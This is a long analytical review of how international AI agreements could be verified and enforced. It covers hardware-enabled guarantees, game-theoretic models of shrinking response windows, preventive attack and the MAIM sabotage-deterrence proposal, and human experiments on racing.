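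Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that governments must first turn their goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector could perhaps check the claim that "this cluster of chips runs finished models and trains no new ones", but not that "we are developing AI responsibly". They group verification methods into three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

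Oversight by people, such as audits and interviews, raises the chance of detection and adds witnesses, but it also reveals the most secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes whistleblower programmes as a likely key part of verification. These programmes can also reach projects that a state never declared. Proofs could ease the trade-off between transparency and security if a developer could show that a computation obeyed the rules without revealing the model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) mentions audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography. But a proof covers only the computations a developer submits, so someone still has to look for the others. Checks built into infrastructure, such as chips that report how a developer has used them, could cover every registered data centre at once, so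 an inspector would no longer have to choose which of five parties to visit.

These methods work better for chips and training runs than for what a model will do or what researchers know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns against relying on current tests of a model's behaviour, because they can't establish how it is inclined to act. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitoring published research might catch those who break the rules openly, but covert projects would have to be detected another way.

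The most detailed infrastructure proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would carry a second, secure processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe agreements in which such chips only report violations and agreements in which they block forbidden work.

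Aarne and Petrie give each side a payoff of 1 for keeping the agreement and 0 for losing a race or suffering a catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state should violate the agreement only if that gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

Chips that report violations quickly would keep a violator's chance of winning close to 50%, because the other side could respond at once, although both would then have many unrestricted chips to race with. Chips that block forbidden work prevent cheating unless a state finds a way around the restriction. That state could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. If this gave it a 90% chance of winning, a violation would be worth about 1.2, compared with 1 for compliance. Blocking violations can therefore make an agreement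 less stable than only detecting them, if states doubt that the restrictions will work.

Both sides also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. China might fear something similar in an American security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each side, and having the device lock if their outputs differ.

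Inspectors would test a random sample of new chips for tampering. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. If a member gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 3 when caught, this sampling rate deters batches of 288 or more. Training a powerful model in secret would take far more chips than that, but a single compromised chip might be enough to copy a finished model out of the system. Sampling new chips also wouldn't find older ones without the secure processor, so members would have to register those and search for hidden stockpiles.

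## How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

Inspectors must find a violation before the violator gains a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates this response window and finds that it shrinks during a pause even if everyone complies. Chips keep accumulating while capabilities stand still, so a state that starts cheating in the second year can advance faster than one that starts in the first.

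### Plan A

Gan wants a test for agreements like Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

Both countries control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

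The pause has an end date partly because agreements tend to collapse. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, by the same account. Another reason is that better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous system on equipment small enough to hide.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so its progress would slow as it closed the gap and had less left to copy.

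In Gan's model, the follower advances through research and copying, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. For example, a follower might be 6 units behind and advance 1 unit a month, 0.2 from research and 0.8 from copying. If the leader stops, the follower closes about 4.1 units in the first six months and needs another six for the last 1.9. In general, catching up takes ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to research when the leader stops. Here δ is 0.133 and *u* is 4, so catching up takes about 12 months, twice the raw lead of six months.

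Gan fits a fuller version of the model to estimates that the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. In the fitted model, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. That share is calculated from the two time estimates, and nobody has measured it.

### Why the window shrinks anyway

If both countries pause and the follower later starts to cheat, the gap is the same as on the first day of the pause, but the follower has more chips. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's own research would therefore go twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Copying doesn't speed up, because it depends only on the gap. In the simple example, the chase shortens from 12 months to 8.2 months after a one-year pause and 5.2 months after a two-year pause.

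In the fuller model, where research also speeds up during the catch-up period, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier in 12 months if it starts when the pause does, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation is therefore fast enough at first but too slow for a violation that starts a year into the pause. The leader could not detect this change from its visible lead.

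### What deterrence costs

Faster detection costs more, and Gan calculates when it costs more than the agreement is worth. In the model, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at another 4. If both pause or both race to develop AI, each expects half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2.

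| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If monitoring reveals a violation in time, the other country can resume development, which leaves both with a payoff of 1.0. Its threat to resume is credible because racing is then worth more to it than waiting.

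Compared with cooperating, a party that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side detects the violation within the response window. As in other inspection games, deterring cheating therefore requires the chance of detection in time to be at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. At that level, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time.

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month while a violation continues. The chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterring cheating requires this chance to be at least 32%, so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will join if *m* is above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The two bounds on *m* are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the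 window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperating raises it.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

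The time to respond shrinks to its critical length at month 18.9. A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay.

Governments might not accept a two-in-three chance that a breakout succeeds. Even at the highest level of monitoring that either would pay for, a breakout on the first day would succeed 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring.

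### What moves the date

The deadline depends heavily on how fast and how cheaply the members can act:

- **Slower response.** If a country needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation can last only until month 14.8. If it needs two, the date is month 10.9.
- **Cheaper monitoring.** At half the cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, so after that date the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. At double the cost, no agreement is possible from the start.
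- **Matched safety research.** If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer. With the risk under cooperation down from 10% to 6.8%, cooperating is worth about 2.6, the critical window is 5.44 months and the date moves to month 25.5.

In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% if both countries race to 27% after a 12-month joint pause with safety research, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the other country's programme continues and remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even after a 24-month pause.

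Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far beyond any of these dates, but two of Gan's assumptions probably make the deadline too early for Plan A. One is that computing power quadruples every year. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement to Plan A in which the total stock of computing power grows by only about 25% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040.

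The other assumption is that the cheating state secretly runs its entire normal research programme. But a state confined to 1.5% of its chips would do research at about 12% of its normal speed. In the simple example, it would take about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, even if it copied as fast as before.

Forethought nevertheless sees the accumulation of chips as a serious danger to the plan. It expects total computing power to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes a runaway advance five times as fast. Using that estimate, Forethought calculates that an advance that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040. Any inspection system would then leave little time to respond.

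Forethought would prefer to halt chip production and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. In Gan's model, halting chip production would keep the time to respond from shrinking further. Forethought concedes that systems that improve through more computing power are probably easier to supervise, and that better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

### Rivals of similar strength

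The follower in the main example has a long window because it depends on copying, which slows down as it catches up. If it had as many chips as the leader and copied nothing, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the baseline cost. At half that cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, which is shorter than 4.4, so an agreement could at least begin.

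When two countries have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Whether an agreement can hold, and for how long, then depends on how big a lead that country needs before the other can no longer respond. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible. If it takes a nine-month lead, cooperation can last until month 5.7, and if it takes a 12-month lead, until month 12.4.

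The follower's prospects in a race also affect how long an agreement can last. If the leader expects half of the control in an open race, the agreement can last until month 18.9. If the leader expects only 45%, the follower gains more from cooperating, and the agreement can last until month 25.7. If the leader expects more than half, the follower gains less and is more tempted to break out, so the agreement can last only until month 10.8 at 55% and month 2.9 at 60%.

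Export controls could therefore have opposing effects. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9. But if the same controls convince the follower that it would lose a race, they also make the follower harder to deter. Gan doesn't model the two effects together.

### Whether anyone would respond

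Monitoring deters cheating only if the country that finds a violation would act on it. It would under the payoffs above, but those assume much milder risks than Gan's simulations do. In the simulations, the risk is 2.3% under cooperation and 80% in a race, so the leader would rather let a violator go ahead than join a race that would probably kill everyone. No amount of monitoring can deter a violator that knows this. After 6.1 months of joint safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader's threat to join one is believable, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

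A much smaller danger doesn't help either. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

Plan A relies on a harsher response, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's after a violation. Destroying them is meant to undo the advantage that accumulated chips would give a cheat. Forethought doubts that either government would go through with it. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return, and the Americans could already have copied their new model somewhere safe. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear first strike would also discourage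 the strike meant to enforce the agreement.

The victim would also have to be sure a violation had happened. Gan assumes every finding is true and public, which leaves out the false alarms that complicate real inspections. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, contrasts a missile launch, which radar can detect, with a dangerous AI advance, which experts would have to infer and would probably disagree about. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destruction. A Plan A co-author replied that open research and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle each case as it came.

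Nor does affordable monitoring guarantee cooperation, because a joint race remains an equilibrium as well.

The dates depend on invented numbers, because Gan had no evidence for how much governments value control or what monitoring would cost. They also depend on the assumption that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that overtakes a leader pausing for the full 36 months still finishes second, because the follower has nobody left to copy and, once the leader resumes, its research is much faster. The deadline matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do lasting harm, for example through an attack.

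### A third state

Gan solves the game for two countries, so the results for three are inferences from the same formulas. The agreement needs enough monitoring to deter the member that could break out fastest, but no more than the member that gains least will accept. Suppose a third state with the same payoffs could catch up in six months. Deterring it would take 0.064 findings per month, which is above the limit of 0.0556, so an agreement that two countries could have sustained on the first day would fail with three.

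The members could avoid this by watching the fast state more closely than the others. Suppose each member pays 9 per unit for monitoring each of the three states, so equal monitoring still costs 27 per unit. Watching the fast state twice as closely as the other two then costs each member 1.15, less than the 1.5 it gains.

Suppose instead that the third state is no faster than the others but has less at stake, gaining only 0.6 from the agreement. It would pay for at most 0.022 findings per month, but 0.032 are needed. The other two states could cover the difference for about 0.13 each and still be better off than in a race.

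A third serious contender for control causes a problem that cost-sharing can't fix. If three equal states each expect a third of the control, and a race among three is as dangerous as a race between two, cooperation is worth 1.9 and racing 0.6, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. Deterring a breakout then requires at least a 50% chance of detection instead of 32%. The critical window rises from 6.89 months to 14.4, longer than the 12 months available at the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would cut the window to 7.2 months and make an agreement possible again.

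Plan A treats most other countries as junior members, because they could do little with AI on their own. Forethought expects that during the 2030s more states and companies will acquire the chips and software for a fast breakout, which would complicate enforcement. It gives the example of Europe catching up, in which case some European data centres would presumably have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then stop a European breakout only with China's help, and could not stop one that China and Europe attempted together.

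## Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that expects a rival to break out can attack the rival's project instead of trying to develop AI faster. Attacks destroy things both sides value, so two rational governments should be able to find a bargain that each prefers to fighting. Sometimes they can't, and one explanation for this closely fits a race for AI.

### A promise that a rising state cannot make

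James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two main reasons why rational states fight. The first is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. The second, the commitment problem, is that a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, even when the states agree on all the facts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

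Suppose State A has a 0.6 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.2 once State B makes a breakthrough next period. The states are contesting a stake worth 1 per period, and the winner of a war keeps it permanently. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff of 1 per period forever is worth 10 today.

| | A's payoff from war | B's payoff from war |
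|---|---|---|
| War now | (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5.0 | (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3.0 |
| War after the breakthrough | (0.2 − 0.1) × 10 = 1.0 | (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7.0 |

To prevent an attack, B can give A the whole stake this period, which is worth 1. But from next period B can get 0.7 per period by fighting, so A won't believe any promise that leaves B with less. A can count on at most 0.3 per period after that, worth 2.7 today. B's best credible offer is therefore worth 3.7 to A, and A attacks because war is worth 5.0 to it. Both would have preferred a permanent split to war, with 0.6 per period for A (worth 6.0) and 0.4 for B (worth 4.0), but nobody could make B keep to it.

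The calculation follows Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In Fearon's harsher version, the rising state makes all the demands and leaves A only the 0.1 per period that A could get by fighting, so peace is worth just 1.9 to A.

A attacks even if it never expects B to attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders had such fears about Russia's growing army in 1914, though Fearon thinks the fears made them more willing to risk a war and didn't cause it on their own.

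Several changes to the illustration would let B's best offer keep the peace.

| Change | A prefers peace if |
|---|---|
| A smaller shift | its chance of winning after the breakthrough is at least 0.35 |
| A slower shift | its chance falls to 0.2 in four equal steps, one per period |
| A costlier war | war costs each side more than about 0.17 per period |
| An uncertain breakthrough | it puts the chance of the breakthrough below 64% |

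Nuclear weapons affect the first and third rows. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons turn a major conflict from a test of strength into a test of how much risk each side will run, which the weaker side can win if it cares more about the result. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, an AI breakthrough shifts power between nuclear states by much less than in the illustration.

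A government may still attack if it believes otherwise. Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence in the same collection, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to oversell AI's military potential, but notes that companies seeking investment have an incentive to oversell it.

### How verified restraint removes the motive

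If B verifiably stops short of the breakthrough, A's chance of winning stays at 0.6. Any steady share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 per period then gives both states more than war would. B gives up the breakthrough but avoids an attack that would leave it with 3.0. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, and compares such restraint to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

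B would do better still if it could break out in secret, so A needs some way to check. The last row of the table suggests how much uncertainty A can tolerate. If B makes its most generous offer, A stays at peace as long as it thinks the chance of a hidden breakthrough is below 64%. If B leaves A only its war payoff in every later period, as in Fearon's version, the limit is about 14%. Weaker inspections can therefore be enough to keep the peace when B offers A more.

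Promises about how a state will use a finished system are harder to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could commit itself not to "trample" its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be difficult if adversaries were sure of both the advantage and the intention, but that reassurance could work if they were uncertain about either. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney discusses the idea of building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to create a system without this rule. He doubts that the United States would constrain itself so tightly.

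Powell also describes a separate cause of war, in which a state fights because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In the illustration, war wastes a total of 0.2 per period. If the two states had to spend more than that on guarding against each other, and a war would end the need to do so, no division of the stake would leave both better off than fighting.

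### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to turn the motive for preventive attack into a deterrent. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. According to Delaney, the paper argues that this is already the default situation and that governments should make it more stable.

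Under MAIM, rivals act while the project is still unfinished. This timing is meant to solve a problem that defeats the threat of renewed racing, which is that nobody may be left to respond once a breakout has succeeded. In Tan's model, the follower has no second strike at all.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a state or developer whose rival shows restraint gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint too. Suppose a racer gets only 1 if the rival disables its project. If the chance of that is *d*, the expected payoff from racing is 4 − 3*d*, so restraint is better when *d* is above one third. If the rival has a 60% chance of noticing the project and a 60% chance of stopping it once noticed, *d* is 36%, which is enough for the threat of sabotage to deter racing. If the chance of noticing falls to 50%, *d* drops to 30%, which is too low.

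Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security must therefore be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing an AI system, yet weak enough for rival states to monitor and disable it. They think projects are probably visible and vulnerable enough today, because training an advanced system takes many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

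The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. The commitment problem gives it a reason to do so, because a state that expects a decisive shift in power may prefer attacking to waiting, even if it expects losses from the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* to argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

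Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and assumes the United States is the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American development by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. It is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, rising to 39% if each is ten points higher and falling to 15% if each is ten points lower.

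### Objections and replies

Delaney's review draws on the original paper, its critics and Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to them, and sets counterpoints beside the objections.

China might not see the danger in time. Many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and spies can report what a laboratory is doing more easily than what its work will lead to. The counterargument is that AI-driven progress would probably take months or years to produce a decisive lead, long enough for China to notice. This argument weakens as computing power accumulates, because a runaway advance then needs less time.

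The lack of a clear red line is a harder objection to answer. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no trigger as obvious as a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that MAIM doesn't yet meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. One candidate for a red line is the point at which AI systems take over AI research, but this may happen gradually. A leader could then advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

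An uncertain line can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which air incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot, and it is probably more cautious as a result. Suppose a leader gains 1 from each of ten steps, but one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, will trigger an attack in which it loses 7.5. If no attack has come yet, the chance that the next step is the trigger rises from one in ten at the first step to one in seven at the fourth, where the expected loss exceeds the gain. The leader therefore stops after three steps, whereas it could safely have taken seven if the line had been announced at the eighth. Ambiguity restrains the leader more, but it also makes conflict by mistake more likely, since there is a 30% chance that one of those three steps triggers the attack.

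A leader could also harden its projects by moving them underground or spreading them across many sites. Rivals would then have to choose between accepting its lead and attacking openly. One counterargument is that computing power is still concentrated, and protecting it would take so much time and money that China could catch up. Building a shelter could also provoke an attack because, by Powell's logic, rivals that expect to lose the ability to stop a project have a reason to act before the shelter is finished.

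Even limited sabotage could lead to war, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces. Defenders of MAIM answer that a state would start with limited measures, which would show it was serious and leave time to negotiate. Delaney suggests that governments wanting MAIM to work could build data centres away from cities and critical infrastructure, so an attack would kill fewer people. China might also accept limits on its own development, which would make it easier for Washington to back down.

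An American policy of deterring sabotage would weaken MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a strategy for deterring attacks on the US AI industry a significant gap, and proposes committing in advance to responses such as economic sanctions. But MAIM restrains the leader only if the leader fears sabotage, so the more firmly the US deters attacks on its projects, the less it has to fear from racing. Mueller argues more generally that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival.

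A state would also find it hard to prove that it could carry out the threat. Fearon describes how Japan, before its 1904 war with Russia, could not reveal why it expected to do well without spoiling its plans. Similarly, a government that showed how it could disable a rival's project would help the rival protect it. The two governments may therefore learn whether an attack would work only after one takes place.

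### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

MAIM's advocates hope that a threat of sabotage will rarely have to be carried out. In the first of Root's games between the United States and China, however, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The two states would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. The threat of future losses can sustain restraint in other repeated games, but Fearon's comparison with two gunslingers suggests why it might not here. Each gunslinger would like to live in peace but would prefer to shoot the other in the back, and a victim of the first shot cannot retaliate in the next round.

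The same logic can rule out every peaceful bargain between states. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but 0.45 if B does, and war still costs each side 0.1 per period. A then needs at least 0.65 of the stake to refrain from striking, and B needs at least 0.45. Together they need 1.1 times the stake, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often that large. He thinks it usually makes war more likely by narrowing the range of possible bargains.

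In Root's last model, AI development also increases shared dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other actors. These dangers could make cooperation to limit proliferation possible. Adding them to the model resembles moving from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game. Rivalry therefore doesn't inevitably lead to sabotage, but a government that recognises only the military advantage of AI would see no reason to give up sabotage.

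### When more than two states are involved

With more than two states, each threatened state may wait for another to act. Suppose a breakout has a 50% chance of success, and success would mean a loss of 1 for every threatened state. An attack would cut that chance to 10%, reducing each state's expected loss by 0.4. The attacker alone would face a 10% chance of a war in which it loses 3, an expected loss of 0.3. A single threatened state would attack, because 0.4 exceeds 0.3. Two threatened states would each prefer that the other attack. In the equilibrium where both choose at random with the same probabilities, each holds back 75% of the time, so the chance that neither attacks is 56%. With five threatened states, the chance that none attacks rises to 70%.

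A state with a weak AI industry fears the loss of its own data centres less than a leader does. Mueller and two colleagues argue that a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice some of its own assets to destroy more valuable ones belonging to its opponent. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it has little hope of competing in any other way. A balance of threats between the United States and China would not restrain Russia.

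A third state also makes an attack harder to attribute. Mueller notes that nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but smaller attacks may be deniable. If the victim has two equally likely suspects and retaliates against one at random, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation in the illustration falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the innocent suspect bears the other 0.15. If the victim won't retaliate without proof and has none, the attacker's loss falls to zero. Mueller calls better attribution clearly desirable because it strengthens deterrence without threatening anyone, though he adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

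Allies can increase an attacker's expected loss. Suppose the project is spread across the territory of the leader and three allies, and each of the four has an independent 10% chance of going to war over an attack. The chance of war then rises from 10% to 34%, and the attacker's expected loss is about 1.03, more than twice its gain. But any war could involve more countries. Allies may also reassure a rival if it expects them to moderate the leader. Mueller thinks this could be true even of a multinational project that excluded China.

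Attacking one project may help another. Suppose that disabling the leader would give a third state a 30% chance of achieving the same dominance. An attack is then worth only 0.16 to each of the other threatened states, so none of them would give up 0.3 to carry it out. The third state would gain from an attack by someone else, as the worst shot in the three-person duel gains when the other two fire at each other, and it might even encourage the conflict. A threat of sabotage therefore restrains an AI race only if it covers every project that could take the leader's place.

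### Unilateral threats and agreed measures

An agreement could set out in advance which activities justify a response, who decides, and what members must try before using force. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, members would start with sanctions and visa bans before moving to force. They would act together to stop a project that endangers them all, an approach called collective protective action.

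Sharing the expected loss reduces each member's incentive to wait for others to act. If five members split an expected loss of 0.3 equally, each bears 0.06 for a benefit worth 0.4. They still need a penalty for members that refuse their share, but they no longer depend on one state to take the whole risk. Because members act openly, the target knows who is responsible and what it must do to end the measures. The rules can also cover a third project, so that stopping the leader doesn't let that project win the race.

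Deciding jointly also helps protect states against acting rashly. Suppose each of five states has a 5% chance per period of wrongly concluding that a rival is breaking out, and would notice a real breakout 80% of the time.

| Who can order an attack | Chance of an unjustified attack | Chance of answering a real breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 23% | almost 100% |
| Any three of the five | 0.1% | 94% |

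These figures assume that the five states judge independently and that any state that thinks it sees a breakout is willing to act. Unilateral threats can therefore fail because all the states may wait when acting has serious drawbacks, or because one may act on a false alarm when it thinks waiting would be fatal.

The drawback of joint decisions is delay. Sanctions can take months to have an effect, and members may argue over the evidence while the violator keeps working. In Gan's model, even a one-month delay in responding made cooperation end sooner. Members could shorten the delay by agreeing beforehand on a few reversible steps, such as shutting down registered data centres, that begin as soon as inspectors report a violation. They would then vote only on more severe measures.

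Some researchers would rather avoid threats of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Barnett and Scher favour an agreed halt, under which they rate the risk of war as low; they rate it as high if states hold each other back through sabotage. In Delaney's more hopeful scenario, though, the threat of sabotage leads the United States and China to negotiate a long joint slowdown, which gives both a reason to develop verification.

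Measures that members agree on work best against small states and companies, which cannot retaliate on the same scale. If the violator is the United States or China, a vote may make an attack more legitimate, but the members that carry it out will still be attacking a nuclear power.

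## What people and language models do in race experiments

The game theory models so far work out what players would do if they consistently followed their payoffs. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by paying people to play similar games and, more recently, having language models play them. Individual players often depart from the predicted equilibria, but groups of people closely follow the prediction that they will cooperate to avoid a disaster when they know where the danger begins and fail when they don't.

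### Two companies and one prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of Han's earlier evolutionary race model on people. They paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved it by 1.5. A safe step earned 1 unit if the rival also played safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe step earned 2.4 units if the rival played safe and 2 if not. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

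A winner that had taken unsafe steps could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had taken unsafe steps half the time faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback, and a winner's setback harmed nobody else.

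Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose safe steps more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, would be related to their choices in it. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56% of steps were unsafe at both levels, and people who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to take unsafe steps.

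At a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe share was 64%. Comparisons with this condition are less reliable because the researchers added it after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% condition and 23% in the 60% condition, though nationality did not significantly predict choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, but they had not planned these tests in advance, so the evidence is weaker. The clearest pattern was imitation. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had taken one. In the model they had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline rate, the link was much weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

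The effect in the paper's title is even less certain. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when players' first-round choices were excluded. After a player's own unsafe step, being further ahead was instead estimated to raise the odds.

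### What the theory predicted

Suppose each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and let *r* be the maximum risk. A player expects the following payoffs over an average race of nine rounds.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 + 9 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *r*)(100 + 21.6) | (1 − *r*)(50 + 18) |

Being unsafe is better against a safe rival when *r* is below 1 − 59/121.6, or about 0.515, and against an unsafe rival when *r* is below 1 − 5.4/68, or about 0.921. So both players are unsafe when *r* is below 0.515 and safe when it is above 0.921. Between these values, the game is a trust game with two equilibria. Below about 0.13, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so the 10% condition is not a dilemma.

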